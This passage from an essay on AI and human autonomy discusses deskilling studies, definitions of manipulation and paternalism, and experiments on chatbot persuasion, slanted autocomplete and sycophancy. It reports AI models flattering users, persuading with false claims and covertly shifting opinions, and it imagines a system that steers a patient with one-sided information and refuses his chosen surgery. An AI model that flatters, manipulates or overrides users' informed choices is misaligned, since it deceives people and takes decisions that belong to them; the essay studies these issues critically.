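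A person who follows AI advice without knowing it is wrong is arguably just ignorant in the ordinary way, and still deciding for himself. A patient who swallows a tablet gets no warning if the pharmacist has misread the prescription, yet few people would say he has lost his autonomy. This argument has some force for patients, who never had the skill to check the advice. It is weaker for doctors, because their job includes noticing when advice is wrong.

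Loss of skill makes the problem worse over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite interviews in which financial professionals said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. They also cite a finding that auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support software were worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. A professional who has lost skill or confidence will find it harder to reject bad advice, and so will get even less practice judging for herself.

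Buijsman and colleagues also worry that AI systems can change people's values. A doctor who works for years with a system built to maximise survival may come to treat survival as all that matters, without ever deciding that it does. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change of values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They cite experiments in which people took on an assistant's bias, mostly without noticing. They consider such changes in values harder to repair than lost competence, which may sometimes return once the AI system is gone.

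The condition is hard to apply. If a shift only has to be discoverable "in principle", the condition excludes very little, because comparing the doctor's decisions over ten years could reveal almost any shift. Requiring that she be likely to notice the shift would exclude much of what she absorbed from her teachers and colleagues.

Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses of skill do no harm. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, and a programmer may lose some ability to write code alone while producing better code with an AI assistant. People often give up autonomy in one task to gain more in pursuing their larger goals.

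Arithmetic is the more convincing of the two examples, because calculators hardly ever get a sum wrong, whereas programmers still have to find the errors in AI-written code. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers, in which those with AI help understood code less well and were worse at debugging it. If that result holds more widely, some programmers are losing the skill they need to supervise their AI assistants.

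### Does using AI make people worse without it?

Colonoscopy offers an unusually direct way to test whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills, because clinics record how often each doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months or so before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with it switched off in the three months after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

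*Brainrot* treats this as proof that AI harmed the doctors, and mentions that the centres assigned colonoscopies at random. But the centres only randomised which examinations would use the software once it had arrived. They did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The relevant comparison is between one season and the next, so anything else that changed in between could explain the result.

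Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether busier doctors hurried. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with real loss of skill. The fall in the detection rate was also very uneven. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen men from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. An unusually high first figure, like the women's, tends to drop on a second measurement whatever happens in between.

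Even with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than before they had the software, though this difference too could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had got worse. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both figures without any loss of skill.

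A before-and-after study cannot show which of these explanations is right, whether doctors lost an ability or merely paid less attention, or how long the effect lasts. Sánchez calls the finding a "signal" that needs testing. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about the study, described their work as hypothesis-generating.

Newer evidence from Norway is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

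| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same weeks, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. So any loss of skill might be temporary.

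The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses, and its results conflict less with the Polish study's than they first appear to. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced group's first and last phases were about 17 months apart, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which is almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

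Losing a skill as an expert also differs from never acquiring it as a learner, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". The evidence on trainees is limited and mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that training with AI was associated with better colonoscopies later.

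Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI, but so far most have measured it only over minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot for a series of fraction problems, removed it without warning, and then set everyone three more problems. In their first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people with a pretest taken without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant.

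That remaining gap may be due more to missed practice than to damage. The comparison group had just worked through eleven problems alone, while 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference is only suggestive.

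The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, while those who did not ask solved 3.86, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. People's results with AI also overstated how well they later did alone. A doctor who judged her skill by her assisted results could likewise overestimate how well she would do without AI.

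How much a loss of skill matters depends on who still needs the skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), including Buijsman, call the change "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who no longer have to search every frame may attend to other parts of the examination, and the change is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or misleading. If the doctor's signature is meant to protect the man with the tumour from a bad recommendation, she has to be able to recognise one.

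### Conditions for keeping a deferred decision one's own

Delegating can be the man's own choice, made on reflection, even if he cannot later change his mind. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore his pleas once he heard the Sirens, and by ignoring him they carried out his decision. Patients similarly give up the ability to change their minds for a while when they accept an anaesthetic. A right to cancel the operation at any time may also be worthless to the man if the system is his only source of news about his tumour, because he may never hear of a reason to cancel. A better condition than a permanent right to cancel is that he can take the decision back, and can learn of reasons for doing so, up to a point that he has knowingly accepted.

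Raz's thesis suggests that his trust should also be justified, meaning that the system judges the matter better than he would. But if he chose surgery because his horoscope favoured it, the choice could still be entirely his own on Frankfurt's account, even though his trust had no basis, and few people would let a hospital overrule it. If the company selling the system told him that it was never wrong, however, the company has deceived him about the accuracy he relied on. The requirement that trust be justified is therefore better applied to those who build and promote a system than to patients. Even a good record may not justify his trust, since a system that is right about most tumours can be poor at judging the rare kind he has.

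The calculation about incontinence suggests that the person must also set the goals. Some patients would rather not, and they can leave the goals as well as the facts to a doctor or an AI system, provided they know they are doing so and have some idea whose values will replace their own. A man might tell a doctor he has known for thirty years to do whatever she would do for her own brother. He knows whose values he is borrowing, and Dworkin could count his choice as an exercise of autonomy. With an AI system he usually doesn't know, because the weight it gives to incontinence may come from a developer or from the average preferences of thousands of strangers.

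A decision can meet all these conditions and still be suspect. After his months of one-sided conversation with the system, the man might tell it that he wants to live as long as possible, whatever the side effects. It could then give him accurate figures and recommend surgery, and he could know how reliable it is and be free to cancel until the morning of the operation. The conditions cover only how he defers to the system, so they miss its earlier influence on what he wants.

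## When does AI influence become manipulation or paternalism?

The AI system that talked to the man about his tumour every evening did not lie to him or threaten him. If it wronged him, "manipulation" is the obvious word for what it did, but philosophers disagree about what the word means.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to judge for himself, and coercion, which makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug. She could convince him that he needs it or force him to take it. She could also make clear that she will be upset if he refuses, so that he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who devised the example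 in 1986, call this last approach manipulation.

Not every influence that falls between argument and threat is manipulative. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is neither arguing nor threatening. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may give a viewer no new information, but few people would call it manipulative. A definition of manipulation has to identify what goes wrong in the bad cases.

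### Five definitions

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising (which probably doesn't work in reality), where a message flashes by unnoticed and the viewer buys a drink without thinking. But a lot of manipulation works only if the victim thinks. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious votes. This works only because the voters reason about what they hear and conclude that he is like them. The proposal also counts too much as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept what a credible speaker tells them without conscious deliberation, and nobody thinks all such trust involves manipulation.

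Gorin argues that a person can manipulate someone with good arguments alone, against the suggestion that manipulation engages reason but damages it, for instance by causing panic. In Gorin's example, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. James, hoping for his cousin's suicide, presents him with the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them through and kills himself, though James has not interfered with his reasoning at all. A sceptic could answer that James is wicked but does not manipulate Jacques.

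Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. The evening conversations fit this definition, because the man could not easily tell what the system was leaving out. Nagging does not fit, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Klenk adds the "roach motel", a website design that makes a subscription tiresome to cancel, as its victims well know. Defenders of the definition can reclassify such cases as mild coercion, but it is hard to believe that the teenager is coercing his parents. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if exposing an influence ends the manipulation, the natural remedy is to train victims to spot it, when it would be better to stop the people responsible.

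Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous without cause. The account would also cover a developer who tried to make men more afraid of their tumours than he thought they should be, even if every sentence they read was true.

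Noggle's account has more difficulty explaining emotional blackmail. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who cooks badly and threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his food. The husband isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since broadened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he holds that pressure does this by getting people to act against their better judgment. But a wife who eats the meal to keep her husband safe may be following her better judgment.

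Defining manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion easily explains why blackmail and nagging are manipulative, but not why Iago is, because he gets his way without putting any pressure on Othello. Most defenders of this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but does not explain what they have in common. It also leaves designers unsure what to fix, since a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

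Klenk's own definition is that manipulators try to produce an effect without caring whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. He tests for this by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one used had revealed no reasons. A persuader would have switched, while a manipulator would have used any method that worked. Feelings and pictures can reveal reasons too, so a frightening photograph is not automatically manipulative.

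This "indifference" account covers Iago, the nagging teenager and the sceptical politician. The interview suit is harder to explain, because candidates usually choose a suit to make an impression and not to give the employer reasons, yet Klenk agrees that this is not manipulative. The account may also fail to count a sincere fanatic as manipulative. A developer who honestly believed that only terror could make men see the danger of a tumour would be trying to reveal reasons, even if the terror badly distorted their judgment.

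The next table applies the definitions to four things the tumour system might do. The verdicts are inferences from each definition.

| What the system does | Bypasses reason | Hidden | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwells on how cancers spread and rarely mentions slow growth | No, he thinks about what he hears | Yes | Yes, if its makers want him more afraid than they think he should be | No | Yes, if its makers chose this because it works |
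| Sends reminders to book surgery every day until he gives in | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses whichever wording got most men to book in automated tests | Perhaps | Yes | No, nobody meant to mislead him | No | Yes |
| Gives sound arguments for surgery, but only because surgery earns the clinic more | No | Only if a hidden motive is enough | No | No | Yes |

The indifference account can be used to condemn all four cases, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a single rule. The case in the last row is harder to condemn, because the man has heard good arguments and may now understand his choice better. Klenk can reply that how wrong manipulation is depends on the context, even though an influence either is manipulation or isn't. But anyone applying the account would then need a second rule to decide which manipulation matters.

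Other philosophers doubt that one definition can cover all manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argues that the word "manipulation" is connected with many features, such as deceptiveness and pressure, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. That seems the best advice for a hospital. It could forbid one-sided risk information, and separately forbid reminders after a patient has said no, without deciding whether both count as manipulation.

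### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

The European Union bans certain manipulative AI systems, so legislators can't easily avoid the word "manipulation". Trickery, as Noggle defines it, requires an intention. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says that she didn't mean to and hadn't realised. The apology sounds odd because people normally assume that manipulators know what they are doing. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a general requirement, that a manipulator must be capable of forming intentions, from a specific one, that a manipulator must have a particular intention, such as to lead someone astray. If software cannot form intentions, then under either requirement it is at most a tool that human manipulators use.

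Some human cases count against requiring a conscious intention to manipulate. In a story by Kate Manne, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. Baron thinks that wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation.

Suppose a hospital's software tests hundreds of versions of a web page and keeps the one that leads the most men to book surgery. That version shows a photograph of a worried family and a countdown clock. No employee chose these features, and perhaps nobody at the hospital has seen the page. If a person had chosen them to influence frightened patients, most people would call the page manipulative.

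Some philosophers respond to examples like this by dropping intent from the definition of manipulation, while others keep it and deny that the software manipulates anyone. A compromise is to say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like", in Sven Nyholm's phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the option of tracing the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

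The effect on a person is not enough to show that they were manipulated. Jongepier and Klenk point out that people can be harmed, or become less autonomous, in many ways that involve no manipulation. Reading an accurate medical textbook might frighten the man just as much.

Klenk answers by looking at the function of the influence. A video site's "watch next" suggestion may have the function of keeping people watching. If so, its function is not to reveal reasons, and the site can manipulate its users even though nobody intends it. By the same reasoning, the hospital's booking page would count as manipulative. Klenk admits that every system built on a language model might count as manipulative too, because such a model produces likely text whether or not it is true. The word "manipulative" would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

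To find the bad ones, he suggests comparing what a system produced for a particular user with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The hospital could try this by instructing a copy of the system to help the man weigh both treatments and seeing how far its answers differed from the original's. Someone would still have to judge whether the copy's answers revealed the man's reasons, which is difficult if he has no settled view of how much he would mind the side effects.

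Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that AI systems are not moral agents, so they have no duties and cannot literally respect anyone. But artefacts still fall under "ought-to-be" norms, which concern what they should be like. A clock ought to show the right time, though it has no duty to do so. In their summary for Tampere University, they compare a pushy salesperson and a faulty delivery robot that each block a walker's path. The walker can hold only the salesperson morally accountable, but the robot still ought not to be like that, and its designers ought to have built it properly. Likewise, an AI system ought to be one that does not manipulate, indoctrinate or deceive people.

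This proposal separates whether a system is defective from who is to blame. The hospital could withdraw its booking page at once and investigate afterwards whether anyone had behaved badly. But the proposal does not define manipulation, and the summary's definition of the violation uses the word "manipulating". If manipulation required intent, a system without intentions could never break the norm. Laitinen and Sahlgren therefore need a definition that does not require intent, and Klenk's idea of function is a plausible candidate.

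### "90% survive" or "10% die"

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, so a patient whose choice depends on which one they hear is responding to a difference they would not consider a reason.

Gorin gives an example that uses this effect. Ms Jackson is ninety, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that is not life-threatening. Her doctor thinks the treatment futile and wants to save it for a patient who would benefit longer. He does not intend to provide it, but he does not want to hurt her feelings, so he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment rather than that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it, and they remain on good terms.

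The doctor told the patient nothing false about the risk and didn't pressure her, and she thought about what he said. Gorin still finds it plausible that he manipulated her, and most readers will probably agree. She wanted every chance of better health, so by her own values she should have kept demanding the treatment. Hidden influence explains this verdict, because she did not notice how the wording affected her. Indifference also explains it, because the doctor chose the figure for its effect on her.

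Gorin then describes a doctor who uses the same effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her considered judgment but that her depression makes difficult. He counts this as manipulation too. If he is right, manipulation can serve a person's own aims, and a rule against it will sometimes forbid helping them.

Defenders of framing point out that a doctor has to describe the risk somehow. Even if she gives both figures, she must give one first, and neither order is neutral. A cafeteria manager also has to put something at eye level. Since some influence is unavoidable, they see nothing wrong with choosing it deliberately.

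The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Jones is riding a crowded underground train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job standing by the door and bumps him off the train just as the doors close. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse Jones for deliberately bumping his rival.

The story shows that the defence fails as a general licence, but not which figure an honest doctor should give first. Her reason for choosing matters. She might begin with deaths because patients tend to overlook them, or with survival because this patient is too frightened to take in anything else. Either way, she is trying to help the patient understand, whereas Ms Jackson's doctor was not.

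An AI developer has less excuse than a doctor in a hurry, because software can show both figures in one picture, such as a hundred small people with ten shaded, and can randomize their order. Random order would still influence each patient a little, but it would not push them all towards surgery. Once a developer's own tests have shown which order leads more patients to choose surgery, keeping that order is a deliberate choice.

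### Steering people for their own good

In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may have done the right thing on balance, but an honest method would have been better if he could have found one. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. Massimo Renzo argues that it is wrong because someone who manipulates a person towards her own goal still does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

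Irving's act is also paternalistic if Tonya did not agree to it, since he interferes with her choice for her own good. Manipulation and paternalism often occur together, but either can occur alone. A clinic that frightens men into surgery to make money is manipulative but not paternalistic, while the reverse is true of a system that openly refuses to book an operation because it "isn't good for you."

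Soft paternalism interferes only when a person's choice is not properly informed or voluntary. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism overrides even an informed and voluntary choice. Suppose the man with the tumour chooses surgery after misreading a 15% risk of incontinence as 1.5%. A system that delays the booking until he has seen the right figure is softly paternalistic, but one that still refuses to book the surgery after he has understood the risk is practising hard paternalism.

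Soft paternalism is much easier to defend than hard paternalism, but it is easy to abuse. A system whose makers wanted fewer operations could keep finding one more thing that the patient had not properly understood.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend libertarian paternalism, which uses nudges to steer people towards choices that are better by their own standards, while leaving every option open. The usual example is placing fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria. Klenk considers even this manipulative, at least when the manager wants pupils to eat better but does not care whether they understand why. Many others disagree, and there is no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

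Nudging pupils towards fruit is relatively easy to defend because most of them would rather be healthy. But in the tumour case, men with the same medical facts can reasonably want different treatments. If the system prepares a surgery booking by default, it will push some of them towards surgery against their own values, and letting them cancel only partly solves the problem.

Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, argues that AI systems can reproduce the traditional kinds of paternalism. Hofmann worries that a system calibrated to avoid harm at all costs leaves no room for people who knowingly accept a risk, such as a man who would rather live with some danger than with incontinence. Hofmann collected examples and arguments and did not try to measure how common the problem is. The article also describes hospital scheduling software that maximises throughput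 and so leaves patients less time to take part in decisions. This also reduces their autonomy, but it is not paternalism, because its purpose is to benefit the hospital.

AI also makes it possible to nudge each person differently. Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudging that uses personal data to tailor the choices each person sees, and Hofmann quotes her description of it as "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". A cafeteria shelf looks the same to everyone, and a parent can complain about it. A hypernudge might show an anxious man a chart of cancer deaths and his stubborn neighbour a story about regret, then change both messages the next day. Neither man would know what the other had seen, so it would be hard for them to notice the steering. The potency of such messages still has to be measured. The same data could also help a system explain a risk in the way each person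 finds clearest.

### Disclosure and consent

Laitinen and Sahlgren propose that an AI system should use only nudges that can be "openly declared, known, and accepted" when someone asks. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level passes this test, because the manager can say that the fruit is there so that pupils will eat more of it. The test is harder to apply to hypernudges, which use data to tailor nudges to each user. People ask about a nudge only if they suspect one, and an honest answer might be that this version worked best on users with similar browsing histories, which gives the user nothing to accept or reject.

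The content of a company's disclosure matters more than the fact that it disclosed something. A notice that a message comes from an AI system, or that its wording may influence the reader, would have done little for Ms Jackson. Telling her that 90% of patients survive would have given her the comparison the doctor withheld.

Disclosure is even less effective against pressure. Jongepier and Klenk note that people can be fully aware that someone is making them feel guilty, and still feel guilty and give in. If the system pesters the man every day to book an operation, labelling the messages as persuasive does not stop them from arriving, so the remedy is to stop sending them.

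Interfering with someone's choice for his own good is not paternalistic if he has agreed to it. Suppose the man chooses monitoring and, knowing that he tends to skip appointments, asks the system to nag him before every blood test and even to frighten him if he misses one. Like Odysseus, he has decided in advance how he wants others to treat him. By Klenk's definition, the frightening messages might still be manipulative, since they are meant to get him to the clinic, and Klenk leaves open whether a user's willingness makes such tactics legitimate. But no one seems to have grounds for complaint, provided the man knew what he was asking for and can call it off when he is calm.

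Laitinen and Sahlgren also want AI systems to discourage deference. This norm is meant to protect autonomy, but it can be paternalistic. If the man has thought about it and would rather let his doctor and the system decide, a system that kept urging him to make up his own mind would be overriding his wishes for his own good.

Accepting an app's terms is a much weaker kind of consent, because a man who agrees to let it "personalise your experience" can't foresee the methods it will use or the decisions it will affect. Klenk imagines that an AI system, like the indoctrinator who troubled Christman, could gradually bring its users to see covert influence as legitimate persuasion. The man's later gratitude for months of frightening conversation therefore doesn't amount to consent either. Even real consent covers only what he agreed to, so asking the system to scare him into having his blood tests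 doesn't permit it to scare him into surgery.

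## How much do AI systems change what people think and choose?

The man with the tumour is invented, as is the effect of his evening conversations, but researchers have run many experiments on whether chatbots can persuade people about politics, shopping and personal quarrels. Most measured how much people's opinions or choices changed. A change alone is weak evidence that anyone lost autonomy, because a good argument should sometimes change a person's mind. It is more worrying if people don't notice what influenced them, and more worrying still if they later regret what they did.

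### Chatbots against debating champions

Some of the largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models tried to change people's views on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a chat averaging nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people about 8.3 points further than a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. In a follow-up of conversations with one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

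Tailoring the argument to the person raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average. Some models received a participant's initial view and reasons, and others were also trained on data about people's backgrounds and politics. Critics fear the hypernudge because of such tailoring, but the small increase is only partly reassuring. A hypernudge would keep adjusting to what each person did last time, while these models had a single short conversation.

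*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of experiments, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table shows how far each human group moved people's political opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

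| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had picked the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and were paid more for being more persuasive. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results significantly. The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times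 as many as the slowed version.

Participants responded to things that looked like reasons but were poor at telling which were real, so people who change their minds after hearing a lot of facts may only seem to respond to reasons in the way Fischer and Ravizza ask. In these conversations, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none). In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

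The same can happen to anyone who listens to a fluent human, and few people would say that a voter lost her autonomy because a canvasser misquoted a statistic. But the volume matters, because a listener might look up one doubtful figure after talking to a canvasser, while hardly anyone will look up 37.

The 2026 experiments also tested whether persuasion changes what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose books. Between 22% and 61% chose a sponsored one, depending on how the system presented the books, compared with the 20% expected from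 random choice. Steering readers toward sponsored books is harder to defend than changing a political opinion, because a publisher's payment gives the reader no reason to want the book. Still, taking the wrong free book or giving away 21 pence is a small loss.

Most of the political effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

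A temporary change of opinion can still be serious if the person acts on it before it fades. If the man agrees to surgery on the evening the system persuades him and has the operation a fortnight later, it will be too late by the following summer, when he would have gone back to preferring monitoring. He also talked to his system for months, whereas most people in the experiments had one conversation on each issue. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

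### Opinions picked up while writing

A system can change someone's opinion without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote with an assistant that suggested text as they went. For some of these writers, the researchers set it to favour the view that social media is good, and for others the view that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey about their attitudes, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts.

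The assistant's slant affected both the writers' posts and their answers in the survey, where it no longer made suggestions. The effect on the posts might only mean that accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing, but that wouldn't explain the effect on the survey answers.

Several of the same researchers tested other issues in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in all, slanted suggestions again moved writers' attitudes towards the position the suggestions favoured. Most participants did not notice the bias. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A brief news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete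 Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study, offers a possible explanation. It describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the assistant's suggestions. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion about crime rates has spent time thinking about crime rates, and she may never reach the point she would have thought of alone.

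Warning participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation. If the result holds elsewhere, a notice that a medical chatbot "may be biased" would do little for the man with the tumour.

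If manipulation means hidden influence, these experiments come close to a clear example, because the slant changed participants' opinions even though most people miss it. The change was modest, and participants may not have held firm opinions on felon voting beforehand. If they had no opinion, the assistant gave them a first one, which is different from replacing a conviction.

### Errors that outlast the machine

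When an AI system changes someone's opinion, the new view may be better than the old one. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, avoided this difficulty by using a task with right and wrong answers. In three experiments, participants sorted cases in a simulated medical diagnosis. Some participants worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. The recommendations influenced their answers, and the people who had used the system kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away.

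A follow-up study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, explains that the rule for sorting the cases was clear, that people could apply it well without help, and that the system's errors were noticeable. The participants could therefore have seen that the advice was wrong, but they picked up its errors anyway. This differs from over-reliance because they repeated the errors when there was no longer a recommendation to accept.

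In that follow-up, unlike with the writing assistants, warning people that the AI could make mistakes reduced the bias they acquired. One plausible reason is that someone sorting cases by a clear rule can check each answer, while a writer who learns that her assistant leans one way on the death penalty has no such rule to check her opinion against. If that is right, a warning might protect the man from a misread scan but not from a gradual change in how much he dreads incontinence.

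Other work suggests the effect is fairly general. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people became more biased after repeatedly using biased AI systems, both in several kinds of task and with a widely used image generator. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who kept seeing a model's predictions changed how they made decisions, apparently because they had worked out which features the model relied on.

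The clinicians may simply have learned something. Junior doctors pick up habits from senior ones in much the same way, and nobody calls it a loss of autonomy if the habits are good. Vicente and Matute's result is troubling because the participants learned a pattern that was wrong by the standard they were supposed to be using.

### Flattery and personal decisions

Language models tend towards *sycophancy*, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

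Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a model that either flattered them or did not. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, whether people believed the reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference.

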